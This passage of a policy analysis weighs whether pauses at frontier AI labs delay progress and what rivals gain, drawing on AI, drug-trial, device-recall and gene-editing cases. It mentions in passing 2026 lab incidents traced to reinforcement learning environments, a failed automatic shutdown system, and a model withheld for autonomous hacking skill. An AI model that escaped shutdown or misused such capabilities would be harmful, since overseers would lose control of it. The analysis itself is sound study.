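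A jump after a pause also moves the frontier back towards where it would have been without the pause. In the model, r can reach one but not exceed it, so the jump can't take the frontier past that point, and the danger is how suddenly the frontier rises. Even with a full rebound, people get some extra months at the lower level. Whether those months are worth a more abrupt rise depends on how people use them.

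When one lab pauses alone, the overhang builds up mostly at that lab. If its rivals are equally advanced, they keep releasing intermediate models, and the frontier continues to rise in steps. The frontier can jump after the pause only if the lab was so far ahead that no rival passed it in the meantime. This is awkward for supporters of pausing, because a unilateral pause also needs a long lead to be effective.

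Large jumps also happen without pauses. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) found that OpenAI's pretraining loss fell about seven times faster after February 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. According to 机器之心, METR did not see a similar acceleration in the capability index. A sudden improvement in one part of training therefore need not produce an equally sudden improvement in what models can do, which is some reassurance about overhangs.

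### When the pace changes or rivals react

The model assumes a constant pace, but the real pace has changed at least once and probably twice. Epoch AI found that the best scores on its index began rising about 90% faster in April 2024. METR estimates that Anthropic's scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval: 1.5 to 2.8), according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). With models from all developers included, the figure is 1.4. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that results from the public models alone could fit a one-time jump followed by the old rate of progress, but that results from the internal models rule this out.

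The formula still holds when AI progress speeds up, as long as the lead and the delay are both measured in months, but each month then brings a larger gain in capability. If progress is twice as fast, a three-month lead represents as much progress as a six-month lead did before, and a six-week pause gives up as much as a twelve-week pause would have. A lab that pauses in 2026 therefore gives up more capability than one that paused for the same time in 2023.

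AI itself is a likely cause of the speed-up. METR guesses that it accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration at Anthropic, but calls this substantially uncertain. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of its research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. If the leader's best model does more of the research, and its rivals have nothing as good, the leader moves faster than they do. If a rival works at half the leader's speed, it takes six months to close a gap that the leader opened in three. L is then six, and a six-month pause by the leader delays the frontier by six months.

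METR's figures give this some support, since Anthropic's scores accelerated more than those of developers as a whole. But METR also offers other explanations, for instance that Anthropic's earlier scores understated its models' abilities. Anthropic and OpenAI are nearly tied, which is evidence that no lab has pulled far ahead so far.

What a pause covers also matters more when AI speeds up research. Anthropic's staff were already using its strongest internal model while the next pre-training run waited, so AI could keep speeding up the company's other research. A pause that also restricted internal use would slow the lab by much more than its length suggests, and the lab could make up less of the lost time afterwards.

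The assumption that rivals carry on as before did not hold in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI's and Anthropic's pauses overlapped. In August, Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, compared the mood to a caution flag in motor racing, when every driver slows down and nobody may overtake. Even a brief response by a rival has a large effect on the delay. If labs A and B are level, with a spillover of a quarter, and A stops for six weeks while B keeps working, the frontier is a week and a half late. If B also stops for two of those weeks, the delay doubles to three weeks. If B instead adds a tenth to its normal pace, the delay shrinks to about six days.

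## What do rivals gain when an AI company holds back?

A company that pauses can lose customers, staff and money to a rival within weeks, even if the pause barely delays the frontier. Four cases from 2019 to 2026 give a rough idea of the size of these losses. In each case, a company held back or withdrew a product but continued most of its other work, so the cases are better evidence about lost business than about lost research.

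### How a rival can gain

| Channel | How a rival gains | Evidence that would show it | What can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers | Buyers who wanted the withheld product sign with a rival | Accounts that leave during the pause and stay away afterwards | The rival's sales also rise when the whole market grows |
| Staff | People who wanted to launch the product leave to build it elsewhere | Departures above the usual rate, with the pause as the stated reason | People leave successful companies for many reasons |
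| Investment | Investors prefer the company with a product on sale | Funding terms or share prices that worsen relative to competitors' | Valuations reflect expectations for many years ahead |
| Computing capacity | Chip makers and data-centre owners commit their supply to a rival | Contracts that the pausing company gave up or failed to get | Companies often sign these contracts long before they need the chips |
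| Product norms | Buyers come to expect the rival's design, price and terms | Later products that copy the rival's, including the pausing company's own | Everyone might have chosen the same design anyway |

Some of these gains are easy to reverse. A customer who uses a model through an API can switch to another company in an afternoon and switch back the next month. Others last longer, because a data-centre contract runs for years and a product that millions of people have learned to use shapes what they expect from later products.

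A rival's growth during a pause doesn't prove that the pause caused it. The best way to check whether the rival's product would have arrived anyway is to look at when the rival began building it. But even a product that was already coming may win more customers if its main competitor stays out of the market.

### GPT-2, 2019

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that continued whatever text a user gave it, and released only the smallest of four versions. That version had 124 million parameters, compared with 1.5 billion for the largest. OpenAI worried that people would misuse the larger versions. It released them in steps over nine months, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), and studied the risks in the meantime.

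Others matched the largest version of GPT-2 before OpenAI released it. *OpenGPT-2* describes how Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues at Brown University built their own 1.5-billion-parameter model and put its weights online. It also points out that OpenAI's strategy relied on the model being hard to replicate. *Replicating GPT2–1.5B* describes another attempt and includes long complaints about Google's documentation and error messages. Patience can overcome such obstacles, so they could not have protected the model for long.

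The Brown group would not have built its copy if OpenAI had released the original. Larger companies would have built their own models anyway. Salesforce published a model of about 1.6 billion parameters in September 2019, and Google published one of 11 billion in October. OpenAI acknowledged in November that larger models had appeared since August. By then, the restriction can't have prevented much misuse, but OpenAI kept to its schedule to give other developers a complete example of a staged release.

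OpenAI lost almost nothing by holding back GPT-2. It had no product based on the model, and Microsoft agreed to invest $1 billion in the company in July 2019, while the largest version was still unreleased. For a time OpenAI also influenced how others published. Its own report, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), notes that the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence and the University of Washington released their GROVER model in stages, and that Hugging Face kept some of its models private. OpenAI had an interest in finding followers, but anyone could check these specific examples.

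OpenAI released GPT-2's weights in stages in 2019, but in 2020 it sold access to the model's successor, GPT-3, through an API and kept the weights private. Several other leading labs did the same with their best models. Keeping the weights private protects a company's sales as well as the public, so caution is only part of the reason.

### The chatbots of 2022

Google announced LaMDA, a capable language model designed for conversation, in May 2021, but the next year it let outsiders try only limited demonstrations. Anthropic finished training the first Claude in the summer of 2022. Perrigo's *Inside Anthropic, the AI Company Betting That Safety Can Be a Winning Strategy* reports that Amodei decided to continue safety testing instead of launching it, partly because he feared starting a race. OpenAI launched ChatGPT about three months later, on 30 November.

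In March 2023, Google opened its chatbot, Bard, to the public, 22 months after announcing LaMDA. Anthropic launched Claude the same month, after holding it back for seven to nine months. ChatGPT therefore had about fifteen weeks with little competition, and by one widely quoted estimate it reached 100 million users in the first two months.

ChatGPT would almost certainly have arrived anyway. OpenAI has said that the model behind it finished training in early 2022, before Claude was ready. Claude may even have sped up its release. One commentator on AI safety has suggested, with only about 30% confidence, that OpenAI built ChatGPT partly because someone there had seen or heard about an impressive demonstration of Claude. If that is right, keeping Claude from the public did not prevent a race, because a competitor already knew about it.

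OpenAI gained the chance to reach the public first because its rivals were cautious. Perrigo judged that Anthropic's decision to hold back probably cost it billions of dollars. In February 2026 Amodei called the decision "very commercially expensive", according to Tech Newsday's *Amodei says Anthropic had Claude before ChatGPT* (2026), and NDTV added that the company had lost its market lead as a result.

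Those estimates may be too high. Anthropic, then a company of 50 people, might not have had the chips to serve ChatGPT's audience. It also took fifteen weeks to launch Claude after ChatGPT had started the race that Amodei wanted to avoid. Some of that time may have gone into further safety tests. But if Anthropic had needed as long after deciding to launch in mid-August 2022, Claude would have come out at the end of November, about when ChatGPT did.

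Google's losses are easier to identify because they include two engineers, Daniel De Freitas and Noam Shazeer, who had worked on its chatbots and pressed it to release one. They left in 2021 and founded Character.AI, which offered chatbots to the public. Google brought them back in 2024 through a licensing deal reportedly worth $2.7 billion. Few cases link holding back to the loss of staff so clearly, since the two left before ChatGPT existed and their disagreement with Google was over a release.

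The evidence from investors is weaker. Alphabet, Google's parent company, lost about $100 billion in market value in one day in February 2023, after an advertisement for its chatbot Bard contained a factual error. The fall reflected investors' doubts about whether Google could compete, but an earlier launch with the same error might have caused it sooner. Google also had a commercial reason to wait, because a chatbot that answers questions directly could draw traffic from its search advertising, so part of the 22 months was probably ordinary business caution.

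OpenAI's most lasting gain was probably that ChatGPT made a free, general-purpose chatbot the standard way to offer a language model to the public. Google and Anthropic both offered one by the end of 2023.

Neither company stayed behind. In March 2024 Anthropic released Claude 3, by some measures the most capable public model at the time. By then, Perrigo reports, Anthropic had raised more than $7 billion and had about 500 employees. In April 2026 the best public models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI had nearly equal scores on Epoch AI's index. A month later Anthropic overtook OpenAI in reported revenue (O'Brien, 2026, *Anthropic vaults to a $965 billion valuation with new funding*).

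Anthropic's recovery is strong evidence that a few months' restraint need not shut a company out permanently. But the recovery took three and a half years and came largely through sales to businesses. Anthropic may have suffered a lasting loss among the general public, whom ChatGPT reached first.

### Police facial recognition, 2020

Three large technology companies withdrew from police facial recognition within four days in June 2020, during protests over the killing of George Floyd by a police officer. IBM told Congress on 8 June that it no longer offered general-purpose facial recognition software. On 10 June, Amazon announced a one-year ban on police use of its system, Rekognition. Microsoft said on 11 June that it had not sold the technology to US police departments and would not do so until a national law governed its use.

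Specialist vendors kept selling facial recognition to the police after IBM, Amazon and Microsoft withdrew. NEC of Japan and Idemia of France were already established suppliers. Clearview AI, a start-up that compares faces with billions of photographs collected from the web, had said in January 2020 that more than 600 law-enforcement agencies had started using it in the previous year. These vendors had won their customers before the withdrawals, so most of their business did not come from the withdrawals.

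Clearview continued to grow. It reported 26% more searches than usual on the day after the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021, but the attack explains that increase much better than Amazon's decision seven months earlier does. Amazon had few known police customers to lose. A sheriff's office in Oregon was using Rekognition in 2020, but Orlando had ended its trial in 2019. The case therefore offers little guidance on what happens when an AI lab holds back its main product.

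Influence over norms is a more plausible gain for the specialists. When the larger companies left, police forces had fewer alternatives to Clearview, which collected people's photographs without their consent. But Clearview could not set the rules alone. Several US cities banned police use of facial recognition, and in a 2022 legal settlement Clearview agreed to stop selling access to its database to most private companies in the United States.

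The three withdrawals outlasted the protests, although their limits became harder to define:

- Amazon extended its ban indefinitely in May 2021. In January 2024 a list of AI projects from the US Justice Department included an early-stage FBI project using Rekognition. Amazon's ban had been about police, and whether that includes the FBI depends on how one reads it.
- IBM won a contract worth £54.7 million in 2023 for a British government biometrics system that includes facial matching. The company said this was consistent with its pledge, which covered general-purpose software.
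- Microsoft was still waiting for a national law in May 2024, when it also barred US police from using its Azure OpenAI service for facial recognition.

### Claude Mythos Preview, 2026

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but did not release it to the public. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) attributes this largely to the model's hacking skills, which included finding and exploiting unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. The company offered the model through Project Glasswing to organisations that maintain important software, for defensive work only. Anthropic's safety framework did not require this restriction. The company's own staff had been using an early version since 24 February, so its research could benefit from the model throughout.

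The public waited nine weeks for a Mythos-class model, until Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*). Fable 5 blocks requests in high-risk areas such as hacking and biology, and a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers most of them instead. In Anthropic's early data, at least 95% of sessions never needed Opus 4.8. Anthropic gave only vetted partners access to Mythos 5, which Free Press Journal describes as the same underlying model with some safeguards lifted.

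The restriction on hacking skills lasted much longer than the one on general use. Anthropic later gave more security teams access. On 30 November, nearly eight months after the first announcement, it extended access to US public bodies, though users still had to be verified (Anthropic, *Verified U.S. public sector cyber defenders can now find and fix hidden vulnerabilities*, 2026).

OpenAI had a model with abilities comparable to Mythos Preview's almost as soon as Anthropic restricted it. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested both companies' models on simulated attacks against small, undefended company networks. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed one simulation in three of ten attempts, while a newer version of Mythos Preview completed it in six and became the first model to complete a harder one, in three of ten. On shorter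 tasks, both models came close to the limit of what the tests could measure. Mythos was better, but AISI dates both models' jumps in ability to April 2026. OpenAI must have done most of the work on GPT-5.5 before Anthropic announced its restriction, so it would have had the model without the restriction too.

Open-weight models took longer. AISI found that GLM-5.2, released in June, was four to seven months behind the best closed models in hacking. With that lag, an open-weight equivalent of Mythos Preview would have appeared between August and November. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gives a narrower range, which implies October or November. Both estimates could be too early, because Mythos was well above the previous trend and followers may need extra time to match such a large jump.

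There is little sign that Anthropic lost business. Its run-rate revenue passed $30 billion on 6 April, the day before the restriction, and $47 billion in May. A run rate is a projection, typically the latest month's revenue multiplied by twelve, so one very good month can inflate it (Willison, 2026). Still, a rise of more than half would be unlikely if customers were leaving in large numbers. On 28 May Anthropic (2026) announced $65 billion in new funding at a valuation of $965 billion, above the $852 billion that Fortune (2026) gives for OpenAI's latest round. About $15 billion of that funding came from earlier commitments by cloud companies, so not all of it reflects what investors thought of Anthropic in May.

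Suppliers of computing capacity, too, were evidently still willing to commit to Anthropic while it was withholding its best model. The company had agreements with Google, Broadcom and SpaceX for more than ten gigawatts in total, according to The Decoder's *Claude company Anthropic nears a trillion-dollar valuation after raising $65 billion*.

Anthropic might have grown even faster with Mythos on sale. At May's run rate, each extra 1% of revenue over the nine weeks would have been worth about $80 million. But rivals gain from that forgone revenue only if customers spend it with them. A customer who wanted Mythos and bought Opus 4.8 instead stayed with Anthropic, which was not possible in 2022, when Anthropic had nothing else to offer the public.

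Anthropic may not have had enough chips to launch earlier. When Fable 5 came out, subscribers could use it under their normal plans only until 22 June, after which they might have to buy credits until capacity expanded. A chip shortage would mean that the restriction lost Anthropic less revenue than it seems, because the company could not have met demand for the model, though safety could still have been a reason for holding back.

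Chinese developers may have gained more from what Anthropic released than from what it withheld. In July the joint *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) examined the latest model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. CAISI is the US government's AI testing centre. The Decoder reported that Kimi K3 was well behind the leading US models at exploiting software flaws, and that the US science adviser Michael Kratsios had accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's models, which means training on their outputs. If he is right, products Anthropic sold to the public helped a rival catch up.

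OpenAI later planned to reserve Astra's strongest hacking abilities for a small group, much as Anthropic had restricted Mythos. OpenAI may have copied the arrangement, or both companies may have reached the same solution independently. In either case, Anthropic had not given up its influence over product norms by holding back, and its largest competitor soon accepted a similar limit on its own sales.

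## What happened when drug companies stopped their own trials?

Drug companies stop their own trials often enough for economists to measure how rivals respond, which nobody can yet do for AI. The four companies described below all stopped soon after a warning sign, and regulators then decided when three of them could restart. The pauses had little effect on which company reached the market first. Statistical studies suggest that a rival's response depends heavily on whether the bad news applies to its own product.

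### How a company pauses a trial

A trial's protocol, the plan the company and its doctors must follow, often lists events that should stop the study, such as liver damage above a certain grade. When one occurs, the company stops enrolling and treating people but keeps monitoring those who have already had the drug. An independent board of doctors and statisticians examines the data and recommends whether to continue. The UW School of Medicine and Public Health, which ran one of the trial sites for AstraZeneca's COVID-19 vaccine, called such pauses commonplace.

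The company chooses to pause, but it usually makes much of that choice in advance, when it writes the protocol. In the United States, it must also tell the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) within seven days about any unexpected, life-threatening reaction that the drug may have caused. The FDA can then impose a clinical hold, often by telephone, followed within 30 days by a letter explaining its reasons. The company can't restart the trial until it has addressed the FDA's concerns, usually by changing the protocol, and received permission.

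Patents make a pause less risky for a drug company than for an AI lab, because rivals can't legally copy a patented drug while its owner waits. But a patent normally lasts 20 years from filing whether or not a trial is running, so a long pause uses up time in which the company could have sold the drug without competition from copies. US law can restore only part of that time.

Drug companies risk being sued if they don't stop a trial when something goes wrong. Trial participants are identifiable people who agreed to take part on the basis of the risks known at the time, and a company that kept treating them after a serious reaction, without investigating, would invite lawsuits. Even a company that cares only about profit may therefore find it cheaper to stop, so a drug pause is weaker evidence of unusual caution than an AI pause would be.

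Rivals also hear about drug pauses quickly. Public registers list most trials, and publicly traded companies generally have to tell investors about serious setbacks. The details can take much longer to come out because companies don't have to publish their full findings. No comparable register covers AI training runs. OpenAI announced its September pause five days after it began, and Anthropic disclosed its summer pause only after several weeks.

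### AstraZeneca's COVID-19 vaccine, 2020

AstraZeneca stopped giving its vaccine in trials worldwide on 6 September 2020. According to Scrip's *Coronavirus Update*, a British participant had developed transverse myelitis, a serious inflammation of the spinal cord. Health Policy Watch reported in *AstraZeneca COVID-19 Vaccine Trials Resume In the UK* that the British trial resumed on 12 September, after the country's regulator confirmed that it was safe. Trials in Brazil, South Africa and Japan followed over the next few weeks. The US trial resumed last, on 23 October, when the FDA allowed it.

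At most six of those days were AstraZeneca's choice, and it spent some of that time waiting for the British regulator. The other 41 days of the US stoppage depended on the FDA, which reviewed the same worldwide safety data as the other regulators and, as the University of Oxford (2020) pointed out, came to the same conclusion.

AstraZeneca was already behind in the United States. Pfizer and Moderna had started their large trials in late July, about a month before AstraZeneca started its US one. In Britain, Pfizer won authorisation on 2 December and AstraZeneca on 30 December. A six-day pause could explain at most about a fifth of that four-week gap. The US stoppage caused a longer delay. AstraZeneca reported its US results in March 2021, three months after the FDA had authorised both rivals, and never won authorisation there. But restarting the US trial in mid-September would have brought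 those results forward by only about six weeks, too little to overtake either rival.

### bluebird bio's sickle cell therapy, 2021

The US company bluebird bio suspended two trials of LentiGlobin, a gene therapy for sickle cell disease, in February 2021. A patient it had treated more than five years earlier had developed acute myeloid leukaemia, according to Global Genes' *Bluebird Bio Temporarily Suspends SCD Gene Therapy Trials after Case of AML* (2021). Doctors also suspected a related blood disorder in another patient. LentiGlobin uses a modified virus to carry a working gene into the patient's blood stem cells. The virus can cause cancer if it inserts the gene in the wrong place.

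As well as pausing the two trials, bluebird held back Zynteglo, which European regulators had already approved for another blood disease, beta thalassaemia. Nobody had linked Zynteglo to cancer, but it used the same vector, as The Hospitalist (2021) explained. About a week after the company stopped, the FDA turned the voluntary pause into a clinical hold, which also covered trials in beta thalassaemia. The hold lasted about 15 weeks, until early June.

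By then the evidence against the vector had weakened. In a statement reproduced by the blog Awesome Capital (2021), bluebird said that the vector was very unlikely to have caused the leukaemia, and that the other patient's doctor had withdrawn the diagnosis. Investors had reacted much faster, and BioWorld reported that bluebird's shares fell 37.8% on the day it announced the suspension. That figure overstates the cost of pausing, because investors were also reacting to the cancer.

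bluebird's main rivals, Vertex and CRISPR Therapeutics, were developing a treatment that edits the patient's own cells and needs no viral vector. The FDA approved both treatments on the same day in December 2023. The pause probably did not decide the race, since bluebird had already postponed its application in November 2020 because of manufacturing questions. The cancer risk had a longer effect. bluebird's product came with a prominent warning about blood cancer, and its rivals' did not.

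### Verve's change of drug, 2024

In April 2024, Verve Therapeutics stopped enrolling patients in its trial of VERVE-101, a drug designed to lower cholesterol permanently by changing one letter of DNA in the liver gene PCSK9. The sixth patient given 0.45 milligrams per kilogram had developed raised liver enzymes and a low platelet count. Both returned to normal within days. Verve blamed the lipid nanoparticle, the tiny ball of fat that carries the editing machinery to the liver, and turned to VERVE-102, which makes the same edit but uses a different particle.

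No regulator ordered this stop, although the FDA had blocked US testing of VERVE-101 for about a year until October 2023. The pause became permanent for the drug, but the programme lost little time because Verve had a replacement ready and began testing it within about three months. In April 2025, Verve reported results from 14 patients, with no serious side effects that doctors attributed to the treatment. At the highest dose, LDL cholesterol fell by 53% on average. Eli Lilly agreed to buy Verve two months later for up to $1.3 billion.

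CRISPR Therapeutics, which was editing a different gene to lower blood fats, reported its first results in May 2025, a month after Verve. It had started its programme long before Verve paused, so there is little reason to credit the pause for its progress. Verve was able to isolate the fault and had a second version that avoided it, whether through luck or good preparation.

### Intellia's nex-z, 2025–2026

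Nex-z, an experimental drug from Intellia Therapeutics, edits a liver gene to reduce transthyretin, a protein that builds up in the heart and nerves of people with ATTR amyloidosis. On 24 October 2025, Intellia received a report of severe liver injury in a patient who had taken the drug on 30 September. The injury met the protocol's criteria for pausing, and on 27 October Intellia Therapeutics (2025) announced that it had stopped treating new patients in both of its late-stage trials, one in heart disease and one in nerve disease.

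The FDA placed both trials on hold before the end of October, so the company's own pause lasted a week at most. An estimated 450 people had already received nex-z (AABB, *FDA Places Clinical Hold on Intellia's Gene Therapy Trials Following Patient Hospitalization*, 2025). The patient died in November. Intellia's chief executive, John Leonard, later attributed the death to an infection unrelated to the liver injury, according to Clinical Trials Arena.

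The FDA lifted the hold on the smaller nerve trial in January 2026, after Intellia agreed to monitor patients' livers more closely (NeurologyLive, *FDA Lifts Clinical Hold on Intellia’s Trial for Gene Editing Therapy Nex-Z*, 2026). It lifted the hold on the heart trial later in the first quarter, on similar terms. By August both trials were enrolling again, and Intellia Therapeutics (2026) expected to finish enrolling patients in the nerve trial before the end of the year. The company had raised about $195 million by selling shares in April, so it could still raise money from investors after the stoppage.

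Alnylam and BridgeBio were already selling drugs for the heart form of the disease before Intellia paused. The delay gave them a few more months without competition from a one-time treatment.

| Company | Pause begins | Company's own pause | Further wait for regulators | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AstraZeneca | 6 September 2020 | Up to 6 days | 41 days in the US | Trials resumed; British authorisation in December 2020 |
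| bluebird bio | February 2021 | About 1 week | About 15 weeks | Trials resumed; US approval in December 2023 |
| Verve | April 2024 | Permanent | None | VERVE-102 replaced VERVE-101 |
| Intellia | Late October 2025 | Up to 1 week | About 3 months (nerve trial), 3–5 months (heart trial) | Both trials enrolling in August 2026 |

In the three trials that restarted, the company decided when to stop, but the regulator accounted for most of the delay. These cases are therefore poor evidence of how long companies would pause if they also decided when to restart, as AI labs do.

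### When a rival's bad news is good news

Another setback in Intellia's market shows how the same trial can first help a rival and then hurt it. In July 2026, eplontersen, a drug from AstraZeneca and Ionis, failed in a large study of the heart form of ATTR amyloidosis. *AstraZeneca, Ionis drug fails big heart disease study in major setback* (Fidler, 2026) reported that the failure improved the outlook for Alnylam and BridgeBio, which seemed to have one fewer competitor.

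The full data came out in August. Gardner (2026) reported in *AstraZeneca, Ionis data spark debate about RNA drugs’ impact* that the results raised doubts about how much drugs like eplontersen add to standard treatment, and that investors put more pressure on Alnylam. Alnylam's drug works in much the same way as eplontersen, by silencing the genetic message from which the liver makes transthyretin. BridgeBio's drug stabilises the protein instead of reducing it, so the doubts applied to it less directly.

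Krieger (2021), in *Trials and Terminations*, sets out the logic behind both reactions. In simplified form, a company continues a project if

p × V > c

where p is the probability of success, V is the payoff from success and c is the remaining cost. When a rival in the same market fails, V rises because there will be less competition. If the rival's drug works in the same way, p falls too.

Suppose a company needs to spend another $200 million on a drug with a 30% chance of earning $1 billion. The expected payoff is $300 million, so it continues. Then a competitor's drug fails, which raises the possible payoff to $1.2 billion. If that drug worked differently, the chance of success stays at 30% and the expected payoff rises to $360 million. If both drugs work the same way and the chance of success falls to 15%, the expected payoff is $180 million, which is less than the remaining cost, so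 the company should stop.

Krieger tested which effect is larger, using about 10,600 drug projects that were in phase II trials between 1997 and 2014. Phase II is usually the first real test of whether a drug works, and each project was one drug for one disease. Krieger compared projects in the six months after a rival's failure with projects of the same age and in the same disease area that had no such news.

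- After the failure of a drug for the same disease with the same biological mechanism, a company was 109% more likely to end its own project.
- If the failed drug had the same mechanism but treated a different disease, the increase was 17%.
- If it treated the same disease through a different mechanism, there was no significant change on average, though companies with few competitors became more likely to continue.

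Companies ended 1.2% of projects in an average quarter, so a 109% increase raises that to about 2.5%. Most companies continued their projects even after the most relevant kind of bad news. Krieger estimates that learning from competitors accounted for about 5% of the terminations in the sample and led companies to move more than $2 billion of research spending to other uses.

Companies more likely dropped these projects because they learned from a competitor than because similar drugs failed at about the same time for the same reason. Krieger found effects of a similar size among projects too young to have finished their own trials, and exits did not rise before the competitor's news. Some companies have said so themselves. After Incyte's cancer drug epacadostat failed in 2018, NewLink Genetics stopped a melanoma trial of a drug with the same target and cited the failure as a reason. Bristol-Myers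 Squibb closed three trials of its own drug with that target.

The study covers projects that companies abandoned for good. Rivals probably respond less to a pause, because the company may restart within weeks.

### When rivals speed up

Medical devices show the opposite pattern. *Recalls, Innovation, and Competitor Response* (Ball, Macher and Stern, 2019) examined US device recalls between 2003 and 2015. It measured the number of days between a company's successive new product submissions to the FDA, and how this changed with the number of recalls over the previous two years. The sample included 16,456 submissions for incremental products, meaning devices similar to ones already on sale. The analysis adjusted for differences between companies, products and years.

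Companies with more recalls of their own took longer to submit their next incremental product, while companies whose competitors had more recalls submitted theirs sooner. A typical difference in the number of recalls (one standard deviation) went with a 75-day delay when the recalls were the company's own and a 42-day speed-up when they were competitors'. Both effects are large relative to the average gap between submissions, which was about 160 days. The overall results for major new devices were in the same direction but not statistically significant, which is unsurprising with only 191 submissions.

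A later version, which Stern presented as *Product Recalls and New Product Development* in the winter of 2020–21, found smaller effects and is the safer guide. According to the abstract from the Max Planck Institute for Innovation and Competition, a single recall delayed a company's own products by up to 43 days, while a one-standard-deviation increase in competitors' recalls sped them up by a little over two weeks. Only companies with a broad product range or publicly traded shares sped up, which suggests that a rival needs spare staff and money to take advantage of another company's trouble.

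The 2019 paper's example is Guidant, which recalled several implantable defibrillators in 2005. Guidant did not submit its next new model for six years, while Medtronic and St. Jude Medical submitted new ones in quick succession. Boston Scientific bought Guidant in 2006, and the takeover probably contributed to the delay too.

The two studies' findings are compatible because they cover different kinds of failure. A drug that fails in phase II raises doubts about an unproven mechanism, and those doubts extend to every similar drug. A device recall usually concerns a well-established type of product. Doctors already know that defibrillators work, so a fault in one gives them little reason to doubt the others. The maker's engineers are also busy with repairs while competitors try to win its customers.

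But recalls can also hurt competitors. *Pharmaceutical Product Recalls* describes how a drug recall can change how doctors and patients see a whole category of medicines, so even companies with sound products have to defend their sales.

### Shared hazards and private faults in AI

If the drug and device evidence carries over to AI, a lab's pause should make rivals more cautious when it reveals a danger in a method they also use. It may encourage them to speed up if the fault lies only in that lab's own product, equipment or procedures.

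OpenAI's pauses in 2026 revealed both a problem that other labs might share and one specific to OpenAI. OpenAI and Anthropic both traced their summer incidents partly to their reinforcement learning environments. Every frontier lab uses such environments, so the news gave other labs a reason to check theirs. Only OpenAI used the automatic shutdown system that failed in September. A competitor whose own system worked had little reason to slow down because of that failure, and could expect OpenAI to spend some of its best engineers' time on repairs. Anthropic's delay to its next pre-training run did not follow an incident, so it revealed no new danger to rivals. If the delay slowed them, it must have been in some other way, such as by example.

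Rivals can tell whether a problem is specific to the pausing lab or shared across the industry only if that lab publishes enough detail. They also have reason to be suspicious, since a lab with an embarrassing fault of its own would benefit from presenting it as an industry-wide problem. Technical evidence that other labs can check against their own models would be more persuasive than a general warning.

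Even a well-documented shared hazard may affect AI labs less than it affects drug companies. When a drug's mechanism looks dangerous or useless, every company that relies on it is less likely to win approval and make money, so self-interest alone makes some of them stop. An AI lab may be able to sell a profitable model even if its training method puts outsiders at risk. In the formula, p hardly changes unless regulators, courts or customers make the lab bear some of the cost. However, the leading labs build their models in more similar ways than most drug companies design their drugs, so a real hazard at one lab is more likely to exist at the others.

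A lab may also trust its own tests more than a competitor's bad news. Krieger found that companies with drugs in phase III, which had more data of their own, did not respond measurably when rivals failed in phase II. Anthropic reacted to OpenAI's August pause in a similar way. It pointed to its own guardrails, treating the problem as specific to OpenAI, and later attributed its own training pause to two incidents involving its own models.

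## Who moved in when biotech companies gave up a technology?

The drug companies that stopped their trials mostly meant to continue once they had an answer. Other biotechnology companies have given up whole lines of work for years, giving others much more time to take them up. In three such cases, newcomers were slow to arrive. Start-ups entered heritable gene editing about nine years after industry figures asked scientists not to pursue it. Genetically modified wheat won its first approval for commercial growing 16 years after Monsanto, then the leading company in modified crops, shelved its own variety. Nobody has ever sold the sterile seeds that Monsanto renounced in 1999.

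### Editing embryos instead of patients

A gene-editing drug such as Intellia's changes cells in one organ, and the patient's children don't inherit the change. Heritable editing changes an egg, a sperm or a very early embryo. The resulting child carries the edit throughout the body, including in their own eggs or sperm, so later generations can inherit it.

Undark's *Embryo Editing and the Push for Artificial Inheritance* (2026) describes how embryo editing would work. During in vitro fertilisation (IVF), a clinic would inject the editing molecules into an egg along with a sperm, let the embryo grow for five or six days and then transfer it to the womb. Gene therapies for patients routinely cost millions of dollars, but Lucas Harrington, a gene-editing scientist who later founded a company in the field, estimated that editing an embryo could cost as little as a few thousand.

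The result is hard to check. The molecules may edit some of the embryo's cells and miss others, leaving a mosaic of cells with different DNA. A clinic can safely remove only a few cells for testing, and those may be correct even if others are not.

In March 2015, amid rumours that scientists had already edited human embryos, Edward Lanphier, Fyodor Urnov and several colleagues asked researchers not to modify the DNA of human reproductive cells. Lanphier was chief executive of Sangamo BioSciences, and Urnov was a senior scientist there. Sangamo gave up little by making this call, since its business was developing gene-editing treatments for patients. Lanphier and his colleagues warned of unpredictable effects on future generations and feared that a public outcry could hold back their own field. In *Germ-line editing*, Gyngell, Douglas and Savulescu objected that IVF had also had unpredictable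 effects on future generations when doctors introduced it, and that nobody took this as a reason to forbid research.

Within weeks, the call had failed to limit research. A team at Sun Yat-sen University in China published its edits to non-viable human embryos in April 2015. In 2018 another Chinese scientist, He Jiankui, announced the birth of twins whose embryos he had edited, and a court later sentenced him to three years in prison. These were academic scientists, and Sangamo's commercial rivals stayed away from embryo editing. Three co-founders of Editas Medicine, another gene-editing company, and its interim chief executive even signed a 2019 letter supporting a binding global moratorium, according to Inside Precision Medicine.

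On 27 May 2025 the Alliance for Regenerative Medicine, which represents more than 400 companies and other members, and two scientific societies for cell and gene therapy called for a ten-year worldwide moratorium on using heritable editing to create children. The Alliance's *Leading Gene and Cell Therapy Organizations Call for a 10-year Moratorium* (2025) lists ways to enforce it, including stronger national bans, no funding or academic rewards for unsanctioned work, and limits on access to equipment and materials. BioNews' *International call for moratorium on genome editing of the human germline* notes that the call has no legal force.

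### The start-ups of 2025 and 2026

The first of a new group of companies already existed by the time of the 2025 call. None of the four below grew out of an established maker of gene-editing drugs.

| Company | Announced or first reported | Known funding | Stated plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap Bio | June 2025 | Raising money; total not public | Prevent inherited disease and enhance traits such as intelligence |
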